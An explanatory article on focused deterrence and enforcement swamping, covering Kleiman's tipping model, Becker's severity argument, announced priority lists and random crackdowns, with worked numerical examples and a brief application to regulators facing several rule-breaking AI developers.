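# Focused deterrence: how an enforcer with limited capacity can deter many violators at once, and what this means for AI developers

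## Why an enforcer with little capacity struggles against many violators

Focused deterrence is a way of enforcing a rule when the enforcer can punish only a few of those who break it. The enforcer picks out a few violators, warns them that they will be punished first, and turns to others once those few comply. American police departments developed it in the 1990s to combat gang violence, but the problem it addresses arises wherever many people break a rule at once, as in a school classroom.

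In *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement*, Mark Kleiman, a scholar of crime policy at the University of California, Los Angeles, compares two classrooms. In a well-behaved class, Johnnie throws a spitball at Suzie. The teacher, Ms. Jones, has nothing else to deal with, so she punishes him immediately, and Johnnie and everyone watching learn that throwing spitballs gets you punished. In an unruly class, Ms. Jones is busy separating Dick and Fred, who are fighting, while half a dozen other children act up, so Johnnie's spitball goes unpunished. The two classes could have the same children and teacher. Either state sustains itself, because the amount of misbehavior determines whether Ms. Jones has time to punish the next offense. Which one she ends up with may depend on a few accidents at the start.

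Kleiman (2005) argues in *When Brute Force Fails*, a report for the US Department of Justice, that offenders find safety in numbers, as prey animals do. Each offender's risk of punishment depends partly on how many others are doing the same thing nearby, as in a riot. It also depends on the enforcer's capacity, which is the number of violators it can investigate and punish in a given period. A violator here can be a person, a gang, a firm or a state.

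### What makes people comply

Deterrence means preventing a violation by making people expect punishment for it. Punishing a burglar may discourage that burglar from doing it again, which criminologists call special deterrence. It may also discourage other people who hear about the case, which they call general deterrence.

The Enlightenment writers Cesare Beccaria and Jeremy Bentham named three properties that make punishment an effective deterrent. Certainty is the probability that a violation leads to punishment. Swiftness, called "celerity" in older literature, is how soon the punishment follows. Severity is how harsh the punishment is, such as the size of a fine or the length of a prison sentence.

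*Deterrence, Criminal Opportunities, and Police* (Nagin, Solow and Lum, 2015) reports that, of the three, certainty has the strongest evidence, but almost all of that evidence concerns arrest. An offender must be arrested, charged and convicted before being sentenced, and each step has its own probability. Researchers have found that a high chance of arrest deters crime. When the German occupiers arrested the entire Danish police force during the Second World War, crime rose at once. Robbery, which visible policing holds down, rose sharply, while fraud changed less. An occupied country is a poor place to study deterrence, but Nagin and colleagues report that modern studies of abrupt changes in police numbers also find large, though less dramatic, effects.

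Deterrence works through what people believe, because behaviour follows the perceived likelihood of capture and punishment, a point Tyler (2025) makes from social psychology in *Perceptual Deterrence*. Kleiman warns that offenders may not notice even a substantial change in the real risk, so an enforcer who doubles the patrols and tells nobody may get very little for the money. For this reason, the systematic review *Focused deterrence strategies effects on crime* compares a deterrent threat to an advertisement, a comparison it takes from the criminologists Zimring and Hawkins.

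### Threatening and punishing

Punishment takes up investigators' time, court time and prison cells, and it hurts the person punished and usually their family. A threat that everyone believes only has to be announced, because nobody has to carry it out. The enforcer still has to keep watch, though. Kleiman points out that for offences that are hard to observe, such as drunk driving, surveillance can stay expensive even when few people offend.

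A shortage of capacity matters only when people defy the threat, but they decide whether to defy it partly by guessing whether the enforcer could cope if they did. If a teacher can deal with only one child at a time, a threat to punish misbehavior is believable to one child but barely believable to thirty who are all about to misbehave.

An enforcer with little capacity therefore depends heavily on credibility, its reputation for doing what it has said it will do. Kleiman calls creating and maintaining that credibility the central problem of law enforcement. A credible agency can change behaviour with little punishment, while one known for bluffing has to punish many people before anyone takes its next warning seriously.

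Bluffing sometimes works. If enough people believe a warning that the enforcer could not have backed up, they comply, and the enforcer can punish the few who don't. But when a bluff fails, people are less likely to believe the next warning, and they may also start to doubt other agencies that never bluffed. The line between a bluff and a credible warning is not sharp. An enforcer that declares zero tolerance for illegal parking is bluffing if it can ticket only a tenth of the cars. If it can ticket 70 percent, Kleiman thinks it may not be bluffing, provided it has good reason to expect the warning to deter the other 30 percent.

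### How numbers dilute the risk

Kleiman calls what happens in the unruly classroom "enforcement swamping". When enforcement capacity is fixed, each violator's risk of punishment falls as the number of violators grows.

His 2005 report illustrates the idea with a car park. Each day, a thousand commuters choose between paying $10 to park legally and parking free in spaces meant for shoppers, where a ticket costs $30. They care only about which option is cheaper. One officer patrols the shoppers' spaces and can write at most 100 tickets a day. If all thousand park illegally, each has a one-in-ten chance of getting a ticket, so the expected cost of parking illegally is $3, well below the $10 cost of parking legally. The city collects $3,000 a day in fines, but the shoppers still have nowhere to park.

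Now suppose that only a handful of the commuters park illegally and nothing else changes. The officer tickets every one of them, so each pays $30 to save $10.

Each additional violator lowers the risk of punishment for the others and makes violation more attractive to people who are still complying, while each violator who stops raises the risk for those who remain. Violation therefore spreads when the number of violators is above a tipping point and dies out when it is below. An enforcer too weak to end widespread violation may still be strong enough to prevent its return. In *When Brute Force Fails*, the book that grew out of the report, Kleiman (2009) gives the example of a riot, where a level of policing that could not suppress the riot is more than enough once it is over.

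This argument rests on two assumptions. The first is that capacity grows more slowly than the number of violations. That seems safe for most public agencies, because someone else sets their budgets and staff in advance. *Preventing crime waves* (Bond and Hagerty, 2009) finds that more than one stable level of crime arises naturally under this condition. The second assumption is that would-be violators notice when the risk falls. If they are slow to notice or misjudge the change, the feedback weakens.

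Street drug markets are a real-world example of this pattern. Kleiman (1991) observed in *Modelling Drug Markets* that police tend to spread themselves more evenly over a city than dealers do, so a lone dealer on a corner runs far more risk than one of twenty. This gives dealers a reason to cluster. But buyers also prefer busy corners, where they can find a seller quickly, so clustering alone does not prove that swamping is occurring.

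### Becker's alternative: rare but severe punishment

An enforcer that can catch only a few violators could try to deter the rest by punishing those few very harshly. The economist Gary Becker gave this idea its classic form in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). He adds up society's losses from crime: the net harm from the offences, the expense of catching and convicting offenders, and the burden of the punishments themselves. He then looks for the combination of probability and severity of punishment that makes the total smallest.

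Suppose offenders are neutral towards risk, so they care only about the expected punishment, which is the probability of conviction multiplied by the size of the penalty. A 10 percent chance of a $30 fine and a 1 percent chance of a $300 fine are the same to them. If the enforcer halves the probability and doubles the penalty, the expected punishment doesn't change, and neither does the number of offences or the harm they cause. Total punishment is also unchanged, because half as many people suffer twice as much, but catching and convicting people costs less. The enforcer can keep repeating this step, so the cheapest policy pushes the probability towards zero and raises the penalty as high as necessary, which the French economist Serge-Christophe Kolm summarised as saying that society should hang offenders with probability zero. The case for this policy is even stronger if offenders dislike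 risk.

In the car park, a fine slightly above $100 would be enough to make a one-in-ten risk worse than paying $10, but Kleiman assumes that the law fixes the fine. Most real enforcers are in roughly the same position, because legislatures cap penalties and courts expect them to be somewhat proportionate to the offence. Even without a cap, an enforcer can't collect more than the violator owns. Dhami and al-Nowaihi (2011), in *An extension of the Becker proposition to non-expected utility theory*, collect further objections from the literature, including the harm an enormous penalty does when it is imposed on an innocent person.

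Enforcers may also be unwilling to carry out the threat. Becker himself noted that judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment is very high. Raising the penalty then lowers the probability of conviction, so the expected punishment may not rise. Kleiman adds that severe sentences need more legal process, which takes time, so severity can make punishment slower as well as less certain. A prison sentence twice as long also fills a cell for twice as long, so Becker's trade of fewer convictions for longer sentences reduces the need for detectives but not for cells.

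Violators may also give little weight to punishment that is far off. Kleiman compares what burglars gain with what they risk. In 2001, American prisons and jails held about 208,000 people for burglary, and 2.11 million burglaries were reported to the police. That works out to 36 days behind bars per reported burglary, though the figure is rough, since counting unreported burglaries would lower it and counting time served by juveniles would raise it. The average take was less than $300. Hardly anyone would accept under $10 for each day in jail, yet people still commit burglary. A burglar faces about a one in twenty chance of a two-year sentence, some time from now. Kleiman suspects that some people might accept the trade if it were offered as $6,000 today for two years in prison later. For someone who thinks that way, doubling the sentence to four years would add little deterrence, because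 the extra time is so far off.

People's poor judgment of odds can't fully explain why Becker's argument fails. Dhami and al-Nowaihi rework the argument under two theories of choice that fit the experimental evidence better than the standard one, and Becker's result holds under both. One is a version of prospect theory, in which people misweigh probabilities and feel losses more keenly than gains. But their model lets the fine rise without limit and has no delay between the violation and the fine, while real enforcers face both limits and delays. Becker himself did not think that actual offenders fitted the extreme case. The studies of seven felonies that he cites found that offenders usually responded more to the probability of conviction than to the length of the sentence. In his framework, this means that they like risk, and the best policy against people who like risk generally keeps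 the probability of conviction above zero.

### Where the ideas came from

Thomas Schelling, an American economist and game theorist and the author of *Micromotives and Macrobehavior* (1978), developed the tipping model. In such models, each person's choice depends on how many others make the same choice, so a small push can move a whole group from one stable pattern to another. Kleiman applied the idea to law enforcement. His 1991 report on drug markets argued that police get more from their resources by concentrating them, and a 1993 article had "enforcement swamping" in its title.

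In the mid-1990s, David Kennedy and colleagues at Harvard helped design Boston's Operation Ceasefire, which warned gangs face to face that further violence would bring heavy enforcement. Kleiman's 2005 report treated such programmes as applications of a simple logic in which the enforcer concentrates its resources and tells the people concerned. Kleiman and Kilmer set out the mathematics in *The dynamics of deterrence* (2009), which assumes that punishment is scarce and costly and looks for strategies that need as little of it as possible. Kleiman's book of the same year popularised the name "dynamic concentration" for focusing on some violators until they comply and then moving the freed capacity to the next.

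### The same problem among AI developers

Companies that develop advanced AI, and the states that back them, could put an enforcer in Ms. Jones's position. Suppose that a rule limits what developers may train or release, and several of them, each afraid of falling behind, break it within a few months of one another. A regulator may have enough lawyers and engineers for only one or two serious cases at a time. A government trying to restrain rival states may be able to bear the cost of sanctions against one of them but not against four. Each developer, like each commuter, can then expect a fraction of the risk it would face if it broke the rule alone, and the more it expects its competitors to break the rule, the stronger its reason to do the same. There are far fewer developers than commuters, and they watch one another far more closely. That could make it easier for them to overwhelm the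 enforcer together, but it could also make it easier for the enforcer to tell them credibly which of them it will punish first.

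## The tipping model and dynamic concentration

Four quantities are enough to work out where the tipping point lies. Let C be the number of violators the enforcer can punish in a month, V the number of violators that month, g what a person gains by violating, and s the penalty. If V is at most C, the enforcer can punish every violator. If V is larger, it punishes C of them, chosen at random. Each violator's risk of punishment is therefore min(1, C/V), the smaller of 1 and C/V.

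Someone who compares average outcomes will violate when the gain is larger than the penalty multiplied by the risk. Once violators outnumber capacity, that condition is g > s × C/V. Solving it for V gives the tipping point:

V\* = sC/g

Violating is worthwhile only above V\*, because below it the expected penalty exceeds the gain. The penalty itself must be larger than the gain, because otherwise even certain punishment deters nobody.

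Take 100 people who could break a rule. Each gains $40 by breaking it, the penalty is $100, and the enforcer can punish 20 people a month. The tipping point is 100 × 20 / 40, which is 50.

| Violators | Risk for each | Expected penalty | Average result of violating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | $100 | lose $60 |
| 20 | 100% | $100 | lose $60 |
| 40 | 50% | $50 | lose $10 |
| 50 | 40% | $40 | break even |
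| 60 | 33% | $33 | gain $7 |
| 100 | 20% | $20 | gain $20 |

If nobody else is violating, a person who tries it faces certain punishment and ends up $60 worse off. If everybody is violating, a person who stops gives up an average of $20 a month. In both cases people do best by carrying on as they are, so both states sustain themselves and are what economists call equilibria. With exactly 50 violators, violating breaks even on average. One more violator makes it profitable for all of them, and one fewer makes it unprofitable.

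### More capacity, less punishment

Suppose all 100 people are violating and a bigger budget lets the enforcer punish 30 people a month instead of 20. The tipping point rises to 75 violators, but 100 is still well above that. Each person expects to pay only $30 for a $40 gain, so the extra punishments deter no one.

At a capacity of 41, each person in a crowd of 100 faces an expected penalty of $41, just over the gain. People begin to quit, and each one who does raises the risk for the rest, until nobody violates. The number of punishments therefore rises one for one with capacity up to 40, then drops to zero. An official who had seen only the results up to 40 might reasonably conclude that extra enforcement doesn't work.

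Kleiman finds a smoother version of this pattern in his 2005 report, with no limit on capacity. If the enforcer fixes the punishment per crime and lets total punishment vary, the total is small when the punishment per crime is very lenient or very severe, and peaks in between. For example, suppose the hundred people's gains are spread evenly from nothing to $100, and the penalty is still $100. At a 10 percent risk of punishment, 90 people violate and the enforcer punishes 9. At 50 percent, 50 violate and it punishes 25. At 90 percent, 10 violate and it punishes 9.

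The extra capacity can also be temporary. Suppose again that each person gains $40 from violating, and that ten people stop each month whenever violating doesn't pay. The enforcer borrows enough staff to punish 41 people a month. After six months, 40 people are still violating, which is below the tipping point of 50, so the borrowed staff can leave and the usual capacity of 20 is enough to make the rest stop. This takes 316 punishments in total. Without the extra staff, the enforcer would have kept punishing 20 people a month indefinitely, and would have passed that total in the sixteenth month.

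The outcome depends heavily on when the borrowed staff leave. If they leave after four months, when 60 people are still violating, violating becomes worthwhile again and the number climbs back to 100. The enforcer has then inflicted 164 punishments with no lasting reduction in violations.

A mostly compliant population can also tip into widespread violation by accident. *The Role of Warnings in Regulation* (Nyborg and Telle, 2003) models this for firms that sometimes break rules by mistake. In the model, prosecution is expensive, and a regulator that puts too little effort into a case wins only a low penalty. Its threats of harsh sanctions are therefore credible only while violators are few. In the formula, crowding lowers s as well as the risk, so a run of honest mistakes can shift the economy from one equilibrium to another. Nyborg and Telle argue that warnings help, because a regulator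 that drops cases against firms that stop violating can keep control with less punishment.

### Al, Bob and the simulated probationers

Kleiman and Kilmer support their argument in the 2009 paper with game theory and computer simulations. Kleiman explains the logic with a two-player game. In each round, Al and Bob can each pay $10 to comply with a rule or risk a $15 penalty, but the enforcer can punish only one of them. The tipping point is 1.5 violators, which is the penalty divided by the cost of complying. Someone who violates the rule alone loses $15 and would have done better to comply, but if both violate it, they lose an average of $7.50 each, less than the cost of complying.

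Al chooses first. If he violates, Bob can comply for $10 or violate too and face a one-in-two chance of paying $15. Violating costs Bob $7.50 on average, so he will violate. Al can predict this, so he knows that violating will also cost him $7.50 on average, and he violates. Each round ends with two violations and one punishment.

If the enforcer could punish both, each would face a certain $15 penalty and both would comply, so it would never need to punish anyone. Kleiman's main point is that the enforcer can get the same result without extra capacity by announcing that it will punish Al if both violate. Al then complies, which leaves Bob as the only possible violator. Bob would be certain to pay $15 if he violated, so he complies too.

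The game also shows that the low-violation equilibrium is vulnerable to violators who can coordinate, because they are better off if they all violate. Al and Bob would both rather violate together, which costs them $7.50 each, than comply together, which costs them $10 each. The hundred people also do better by all violating, since each then makes $20 a month instead of nothing. If they chose one after another, each seeing what the earlier ones had done, the reasoning that led Al to violate would lead all hundred to do so. In Bond and Hagerty's model, too, when both a high-crime and a low-crime equilibrium exist, would-be offenders are better off in the high-crime one.

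Kleiman's book describes a simulation of people who, unlike Al and Bob, don't calculate perfectly. samil's *Crime - punishment simulator*, a program by a user of the mathematical software MATLAB, reproduces its rules. A probation officer supervises a group of clients. Each week some of them break a rule, and the officer can punish at most eight of those who do. Each client starts with a random probability of violating on any given day. That probability rises every time the client gets away with a violation and falls every time the officer punishes one. The clients don't know their odds of being punished and learn only from what happens to them.

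Random punishment can fail under such rules. Suppose, for illustration, that each punishment lowers a client's chance of violating by 10 percentage points and each escape raises it by 4. If the officer punishes one violation in five, the one punishment lowers the chance by 10 points and the four escapes raise it by 16, for a net rise of 6. To lower the chance on average, the officer has to punish more than about 29 percent of violations. An officer who spreads limited capacity over everyone may never reach that rate, but can easily reach it for a few chosen clients by punishing every violation they commit.

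Kleiman and Kilmer ran Monte Carlo simulations, in which a computer plays out the same rules many times with different random draws so that one lucky run doesn't decide the result. They report that if potential offenders are "sufficiently deterrable", dynamic concentration can tip a population into compliance with less punishment than random enforcement needs, especially when warnings come first. Warnings plausibly help because people who believe them don't have to be punished to learn that the risk has gone up.

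### Dynamic concentration, month by month

In the earlier example, all hundred people start out violating, and the enforcer can punish 20 of them. Under random enforcement, each person's expected penalty is $20 and the gain from violating is $40, so everyone keeps violating month after month.

In the first month, the enforcer names 20 of the 100 violators and tells them it will spend all its capacity on them. Any of the 20 who violates is now certain to be punished, whatever the other 19 do, so violating means losing $60. If they believe the warning, all 20 stop and the enforcer punishes nobody. The other 80 keep violating, for now at no risk.

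In the second month, the enforcer keeps watching the first group and names 20 more people. Since the first group is complying, all 20 punishments are available for the second. The enforcer names a third group in the third month, after which 60 people are complying and 40 are still violating, which is below the tipping point. The enforcer can now go back to punishing at random, because each of the remaining 40 faces an expected penalty of $50 for a gain of $40.

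The warnings might not work. Suppose each group stops only after the enforcer has punished everyone in it once. The enforcer then needs 60 punishments over three months to stop three groups. Random enforcement would have used the same number in that time without changing anyone's behaviour.

A larger first group would speed things up but leave a thinner margin. The enforcer could threaten 49 people at once, but if all of them defied it, each would face an expected penalty of $40.82, only 82 cents more than the gain from violating. Anyone who slightly underestimated the risk would keep violating. With 20 people, the margin is $60.

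Even with small groups, the plan is weak in the third month, when the enforcer can punish only 20 of the 60 people it threatens. If all 60 violated together and it chose among them at random, each would expect to pay only $33, so they would gain by violating. With 49 people or fewer, the threat works even if they all act together. With more, the enforcer has to rely on people not violating together or decide in advance whom to punish first, as it did with Al. People who never comply make this harder because they use up capacity every month. *Making the Most of Limited Government Capacity* (2021) includes this problem in its analysis of priority orders.

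People outside the first group can keep doing harm until the enforcer turns to them. In this example, 80 people violate without fear of punishment during the first month, which makes no difference because they were all violating anyway. But if random enforcement had been deterring some people, moving capacity away from them could lead to new violations, which the enforcer would have to weigh against the compliance gained in the first group.

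Kleiman's 2005 report proposes four principles to replace what he calls brute force: predictability, swiftness, concentration and communication. Enforcers can concentrate on particular offences, particular offenders, or particular times and places. He calls this "targeted zero tolerance", because no enforcer with finite resources can have zero tolerance for everything. For communication, he recommends delivering warnings directly and personally to the people and groups most likely to offend.

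The formula treats a penalty next year as equal to a penalty tomorrow, so the case for predictability and swiftness has to come from outside it. Kleiman describes an American system in which most offences go undetected or bring only trivial punishment, while a few offenders receive very severe sentences, almost at random and long after the event. He grants that this would work well if people were perfectly rational. But many offenders are impulsive or badly informed, and he expects that quick and predictable penalties will usually, though not always, deter them more for the same total punishment. He cites the HOPE probation scheme and a High Point crackdown on drug dealing that relied on few arrests as evidence that real agencies can run such programmes.

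### When more enforcement makes crime worse

In the model so far, extra capacity is at worst wasted. Bond and Hagerty show that it can do harm when people choose how serious an offence to commit.

In the basic version of their model, two people each choose between no crime, a moderate crime and a severe crime. The enforcer can investigate only one of them. It sees an imperfect signal of what each has done, and its best policy is to investigate whoever looks worse. If both commit the severe crime, each has a one-in-two chance of punishment. If only one does, the enforcer is more likely to investigate that person.

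Suppose the maximum penalty for either crime is $100 and the enforcer picks out a lone severe offender 90 percent of the time. If the severe crime is worth between $50 and $90 to each potential offender, no crime and severe crime can both be self-sustaining outcomes. This is the tipping model with imperfect detection.

Becker's argument implies the maximum penalty for every offence. Bond and Hagerty find that a lighter penalty for the moderate crime works better during a crime wave. It gives severe offenders a reason to switch to the moderate crime, and an offender who switches also looks less suspicious than one who doesn't. The severe-crime equilibrium can then collapse to no crime, so the lighter penalty can work even though nobody ends up committing the moderate crime. In calmer times, the same penalty can backfire by tempting people who would otherwise have complied to commit the moderate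 crime.

The result about extra resources depends on the step between moderate and severe crime. In one example, the enforcer's information is so good that it always investigates whoever has committed the worst offence. The moderate crime is worth $82.50 to each person and carries a $60 penalty, while the severe crime is worth $165 and carries a $100 penalty. Each crime is worth more than its penalty, so nobody can be fully deterred.

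With four people to each investigator, all committing the moderate crime, each has a one-in-four chance of a $60 penalty and gains $67.50 on average. Anyone who moves up to the severe crime stands out, pays a $100 penalty for certain and keeps $65, so everyone sticks to the moderate crime. With three people per investigator, the risk of being penalized for the moderate crime rises to one in three, and the average gain falls to $62.50. The severe crime still yields $65, because its penalty was already certain, so the extra enforcement leads people to move up to it.

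Bond and Hagerty prove this only under limited conditions, although they say the effect holds more widely. The proof assumes that there are more than two people per investigator, that the moderate crime is halfway between none and severe, that its penalty is not too high, that signals are sufficiently accurate, and that the population settles on the lowest level of crime that can sustain itself. The same increase in resources also makes people more likely to commit no crime, so the numbers committing no crime and severe crime may both rise.

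Under the same assumption about where the population settles, spending the money on better information reduces crime without this side effect. Bond and Hagerty suggest that community policing works partly this way. Officers on foot reach emergencies more slowly than officers in cars, but residents find it easier to talk to them, so the police get a better idea of whom to investigate.

### How much depends on the assumptions

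The tipping model depends on enforcement capacity staying roughly fixed as violations multiply. Bond and Hagerty give the example of a tax inspector who intends to audit every return with deductions above $100,000 but can't when unusually many arrive. Most economic models of enforcement had ignored this limit. Bond and Hagerty cite *Crime Rates and Expected Sanctions* (2001), by Oren Bar-Gill and Alon Harel, for several reasons why the chance of investigation may change with the number of offenders. Becker analyzed how expected punishment affects the crime rate, and Bar-Gill and Harel also consider the reverse effect.

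That influence could help the enforcer. A jump in burglaries may persuade a city to hire more detectives or move them from other work. In the example of the hundred, suppose the enforcer could add one punishment for every four violators beyond the first 20. If everybody violated, its capacity would reach 40, exactly enough to cancel the profit from violating. Any larger increase would remove the high-violation equilibrium. Whether an agency can be swamped therefore depends on how quickly it can get help, as well as on its normal staffing.

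Equal gains are unrealistic. If gains are instead spread evenly between $20 and $60, the average is still $40. With a capacity of 20, universal violation can still just sustain itself, and the tipping point is still 50. But breaking up widespread violation now takes a capacity of only 23, down from 41. With a capacity of 23, the expected penalty for a crowd of 100 is $23, enough to stop the seven or eight people with the least to gain. That raises the risk for everyone else, so a few more stop, and so on until nobody is violating. An enforcer facing a mixed population may therefore be much closer to success than it would calculate from the simple formula. It also has a reason to start with the people who have the least to gain, if it can tell who they are.

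People also have to know their risk, at least roughly, which is harder in the low-violation equilibrium. When everyone complies, the enforcer punishes nobody, so people have no recent evidence that a lone violator would certainly be punished. A newcomer might test the rule because nobody ever seems to get punished. One prompt punishment would correct that mistake, unless too many newcomers make it in the same month.

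Tipping can also happen without an overstretched enforcer. *Modeling the Underlying Dynamics of the Spread of Crime* (McMillon, Simon and Morenoff, 2014) models crime much as epidemiologists model a disease. In its main model, people move among five states, depending on whether they are active in crime, in prison, or have been in prison before. In some versions, people can enter crime only through contact with someone already active. The model has a threshold between low-crime and high-crime equilibria, similar to the threshold at which an infection becomes an epidemic. This threshold doesn't depend on punishment becoming less likely as crime spreads.

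Either swamping or contagion could explain why crime in a city jumps and then stays high. If the cause is swamping, the enforcer has to restore the risk of punishment. If it is contagion, helping active offenders quit could reduce crime even if that risk stayed the same. McMillon and colleagues assumed uniform populations and used no empirical data, so their model cannot show which explanation is right for any real city. A later paper, *A dynamical systems analysis of criminal behavior*, applies this kind of model to survey data on young people.

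Simulations are useful for checking whether a conclusion follows from a set of rules, and whether it still holds when the rules change a little. Erev and colleagues (2010) started from the game-theoretic result that rational people don't want to be the first to violate, then used a simulation to explore how well policies based on it would work among people who aren't fully rational.

But a simulation can't show whether real people follow the rules its programmer chose. In the made-up example of the probationers, each escape raised a client's chance of violating by 4 percentage points and each punishment lowered it by 10. Punishing one violation in five made clients worse, because the four escapes added 16 points. If each escape added only 2 points, the four would add 8, and random enforcement would work with the same officer and the same capacity. Finding out which number is closer to the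 truth requires observing how people behave after they get away with a violation.

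## Announced priority lists and their rivals in game theory

Al and Bob both complied once the enforcer had announced that it would punish Al first. An enforcer can deter a crowd of any size in the same way, by publishing a priority list of whom it will punish first, second and so on if they don't comply, and then sticking to it. Economists call this divide and conquer, because people can no longer rely on other people's violations to shield them from punishment.

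### Why a known order works

Suppose the enforcer can punish only one person a month instead of 20, while each of the hundred people still gains $40 by violating and faces a $100 penalty. Under random enforcement, if all 100 violate, each expects to pay $1, so the threat has almost no effect. The enforcer could instead number everyone from 1 to 100 and announce that it will punish the violator with the lowest number.

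Person 1 has the lowest number whatever the other 99 do. If she violates, she is certain to lose $60, so she complies. Person 2 can predict this and knows he would be the lowest-numbered violator, so he complies too. The same reasoning leads person 3 to comply, and so on down the list.

*Making the Most of Limited Government Capacity* proves the general case by induction. Person 1 has nobody ahead of them on the list, so they would face certain punishment for violating and therefore comply. If the first k people comply, person k + 1 would face certain punishment too, and also complies. All hundred people therefore comply, and the enforcer never uses its one punishment. Everyone violating is no longer an equilibrium, because person 1 would never violate.

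The proof in that paper concerns a tax office. Suppose each taxpayer owes $100 and the office can audit a fifth of them. If the office audits at random, the amount people will pay voluntarily can settle anywhere between $20 and $100, depending on what they expect one another to do. If it audits in a known order, it can ask for just under $100 and everyone pays.

An announced priority list works only if people reason many steps ahead. Person 100 complies only after thinking through the choices of 99 others. A capacity of 20 shortens the chain to five steps, because the first 20 people all face certain punishment, then the next 20, and so on. Even five steps may be too many, since Kapon, Del Carpio and Chassang (2024) note in *Using Divide-and-Conquer to Improve Tax Collection* that people in laboratory experiments rarely think more than two or three steps ahead.

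A little doubt about whether others will comply can also make deterrence fail when capacity is tiny. Suppose person 100 thinks that each person ahead has a 1 percent chance of violating anyway. There is then only a 37 percent chance that all 99 comply and the single punishment is left for person 100. The expected penalty of $37 is less than the $40 gain, so person 100 violates. With a capacity of 20, the same doubt would hardly matter, because 20 people ahead would have to violate before person 100 was safe.

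Kapon and colleagues avoid the reasoning problem with a form of dynamic concentration called Prioritized Iterative Enforcement. The enforcer issues threats in batches, each no larger than its remaining capacity, so nobody has to predict what others will do. The method adds explicit rules for the order and size of the batches.

The proof also assumes that violators can't pay one another. If all hundred people violated and the enforcer had a capacity of one, person 1 would lose $60 and the other 99 would gain $40 each. The 99 could cover her loss by paying about 61 cents each. Any group that can share its gains and losses profits from violating together if it is larger than the tipping point. But the group would need a way to make its members keep the deal. If the others pay person 1 in advance, she can keep the money and comply. If they promise to pay her afterwards, they can refuse, and no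 court will enforce a contract to break the law.

### When some people won't comply

Some violators keep violating whatever the threat. A taxpayer may have no money, may never have opened the letter, or may know that the tax office has made a mistake and expect to win. Each of them uses up a punishment that the enforcer could otherwise have used to threaten someone further down the list.

The enforcer can punish a fraction α of the population, and a fraction q of the population can't be deterred. Suppose there are 100 people, α is 0.2 and q is 0.25. The enforcer threatens the first 20 people. Fifteen comply and five don't, so the enforcer has 15 punishments left and can threaten the next 15 people. About four of those defy the threat, leaving 11 punishments for the next 11 people, and so on. The batches keep shrinking and add up to 80 people.

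A quicker calculation gives the same number. The enforcer runs out of capacity once it has met 20 undeterrable people. If a quarter of the people on the list are undeterrable, that happens around the 80th name. In general, the threat reaches a fraction α/q of the population, or everyone if α is at least q.

| Undeterrable share | People the threat reaches | Comply | Receive punishment | Go free |
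|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 90 | 10 | 0 |
| 20% | 100 | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| 25% | 80 | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| 50% | 40 | 20 | 20 | 60 |

When the undeterrable share is 25 percent, 15 of the 20 people who go free could have complied but didn't, because they knew the enforcer would run out of punishments before it got to them. When the share is 50 percent, 30 people are in that position.

These figures are averages for a large population. In a real group of 100, the twentieth undeterrable person might be at number 70 or 90, so people near the boundary can't be sure whether the enforcer would reach them. Luck matters most when capacity is very small. With a capacity of one and an undeterrable share of 5 percent, the first undeterrable person is on average the twentieth name on the list, but could be the first name.

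An enforcer can sometimes do better by switching from a strict list to random enforcement. If 25 percent of people are undeterrable, the list leaves 40 people violating, which is below the tipping point of 50. Switching to random enforcement then gives each violator an expected penalty of $50 for a $40 gain, so the 15 remaining violators who can be deterred comply. If 50 percent are undeterrable, the list leaves 80 people violating. Switching then would cut the expected penalty to $25, and the 20 people who had complied would go back to violating.

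Kapon and colleagues prove that, in a large population, threatening people in the right order raises at least as much revenue on average as any other scheme. Their proof applies to a tax office that can collect only what people owe. In the example of the hundred, however, the penalty is two and a half times the gain, so a lottery can help at the end.

The enforcer can also reduce q by asking for less. Suppose that 40 of 100 taxpayers can't pay a bill of $100, but only 20 can't pay $80. With unlimited capacity, the office would collect $6,000 from the 60 people who can pay $100, and only slightly more, $6,400, from the 80 who can pay $80. With a capacity of 20, the office can reach only 50 people if it bills them $100, and it collects $3,000 from the 30 who pay. If it bills $80, it can reach all 100 and still collect $6,400.

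### Whom to put first

If the threat can't reach everyone, the enforcer has to decide whom to leave at the bottom. Kapon and colleagues rank each person by

(1 − q)D / qλ

D is what the enforcer gains if the person complies, λ is the capacity it takes to punish them, and q is the probability that they won't comply. The numerator is the expected gain from threatening the person, and the denominator is the capacity the enforcer expects to use. For a rule that isn't about money, the natural substitute for D is the harm that compliance prevents.

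For example, a large firm might owe $10 million, have an even chance of refusing to pay, and take four investigators to pursue. Its score is (0.5 × 10) / (0.5 × 4), or 2.5. A small firm might owe $2 million, have a 10 percent chance of refusing, and take one investigator. Its score is (0.9 × 2) / (0.1 × 1), or 18. The small firm goes first, although it owes a fifth as much, because firms like it bring in $18 million for each investigator the enforcer expects to use, compared with $2.5 million for firms like the large one.

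The rule therefore favours people who will probably comply, since threatening them uses almost no enforcement capacity. The score matters mainly for deciding whom the threat will not reach, though the ranking may seem backwards to an enforcer who wants to start with the worst violator. In a large population, changing the order among the people the threat does reach doesn't change the total, so an enforcer could start with a case it is sure to win.

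Violators who know how the rule works can move down the list by looking stubborn or by hiring enough lawyers to look expensive to pursue. The enforcer would do better to estimate q and λ from evidence that violators can't easily fake.

### Announced crackdowns and hidden patrols

Economists had earlier studied the related question of whether an enforcer should tell people where it is looking. Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, uses speeding as a metaphor for school exams. Suppose there are ten stretches of road, and on each one a driver gains $40 by speeding but is fined $100 if the police are watching. If the police can watch two stretches and keep the locations secret, the expected fine is $20, so everyone speeds everywhere. If they announce the locations, nobody speeds on those two stretches. If the police can watch five stretches, secret patrols raise the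 expected fine to $50 and nobody speeds anywhere, while announced patrols would leave five stretches free for speeding.

Secrecy thus works when the enforcer has enough capacity to deter people with a thinly spread risk, and announcements work when it doesn't. The choice also depends on how much people gain from the violation. If speeding were worth $60, the police would deter more of it by announcing where the five cars were. Lazear concludes that an enforcer should concentrate incentives on people who find the desired behaviour hard. For students who find learning hard, this means telling them exactly what the test will cover.

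Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2010), in *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns*, apply the idea to policing in general. In their opening example, half of 100 citizens would never commit a crime, and the other half would unless certain of getting caught. The police can check 50 people. If they choose at random, everyone faces a 50 percent risk, which deters no one, so 50 people commit a crime. Suppose instead that half the citizens have brown eyes and half have blue, eye colour is unrelated to crime, and the police check every brown-eyed citizen and nobody else. Then only the 25 crime-prone people with blue eyes commit a crime.

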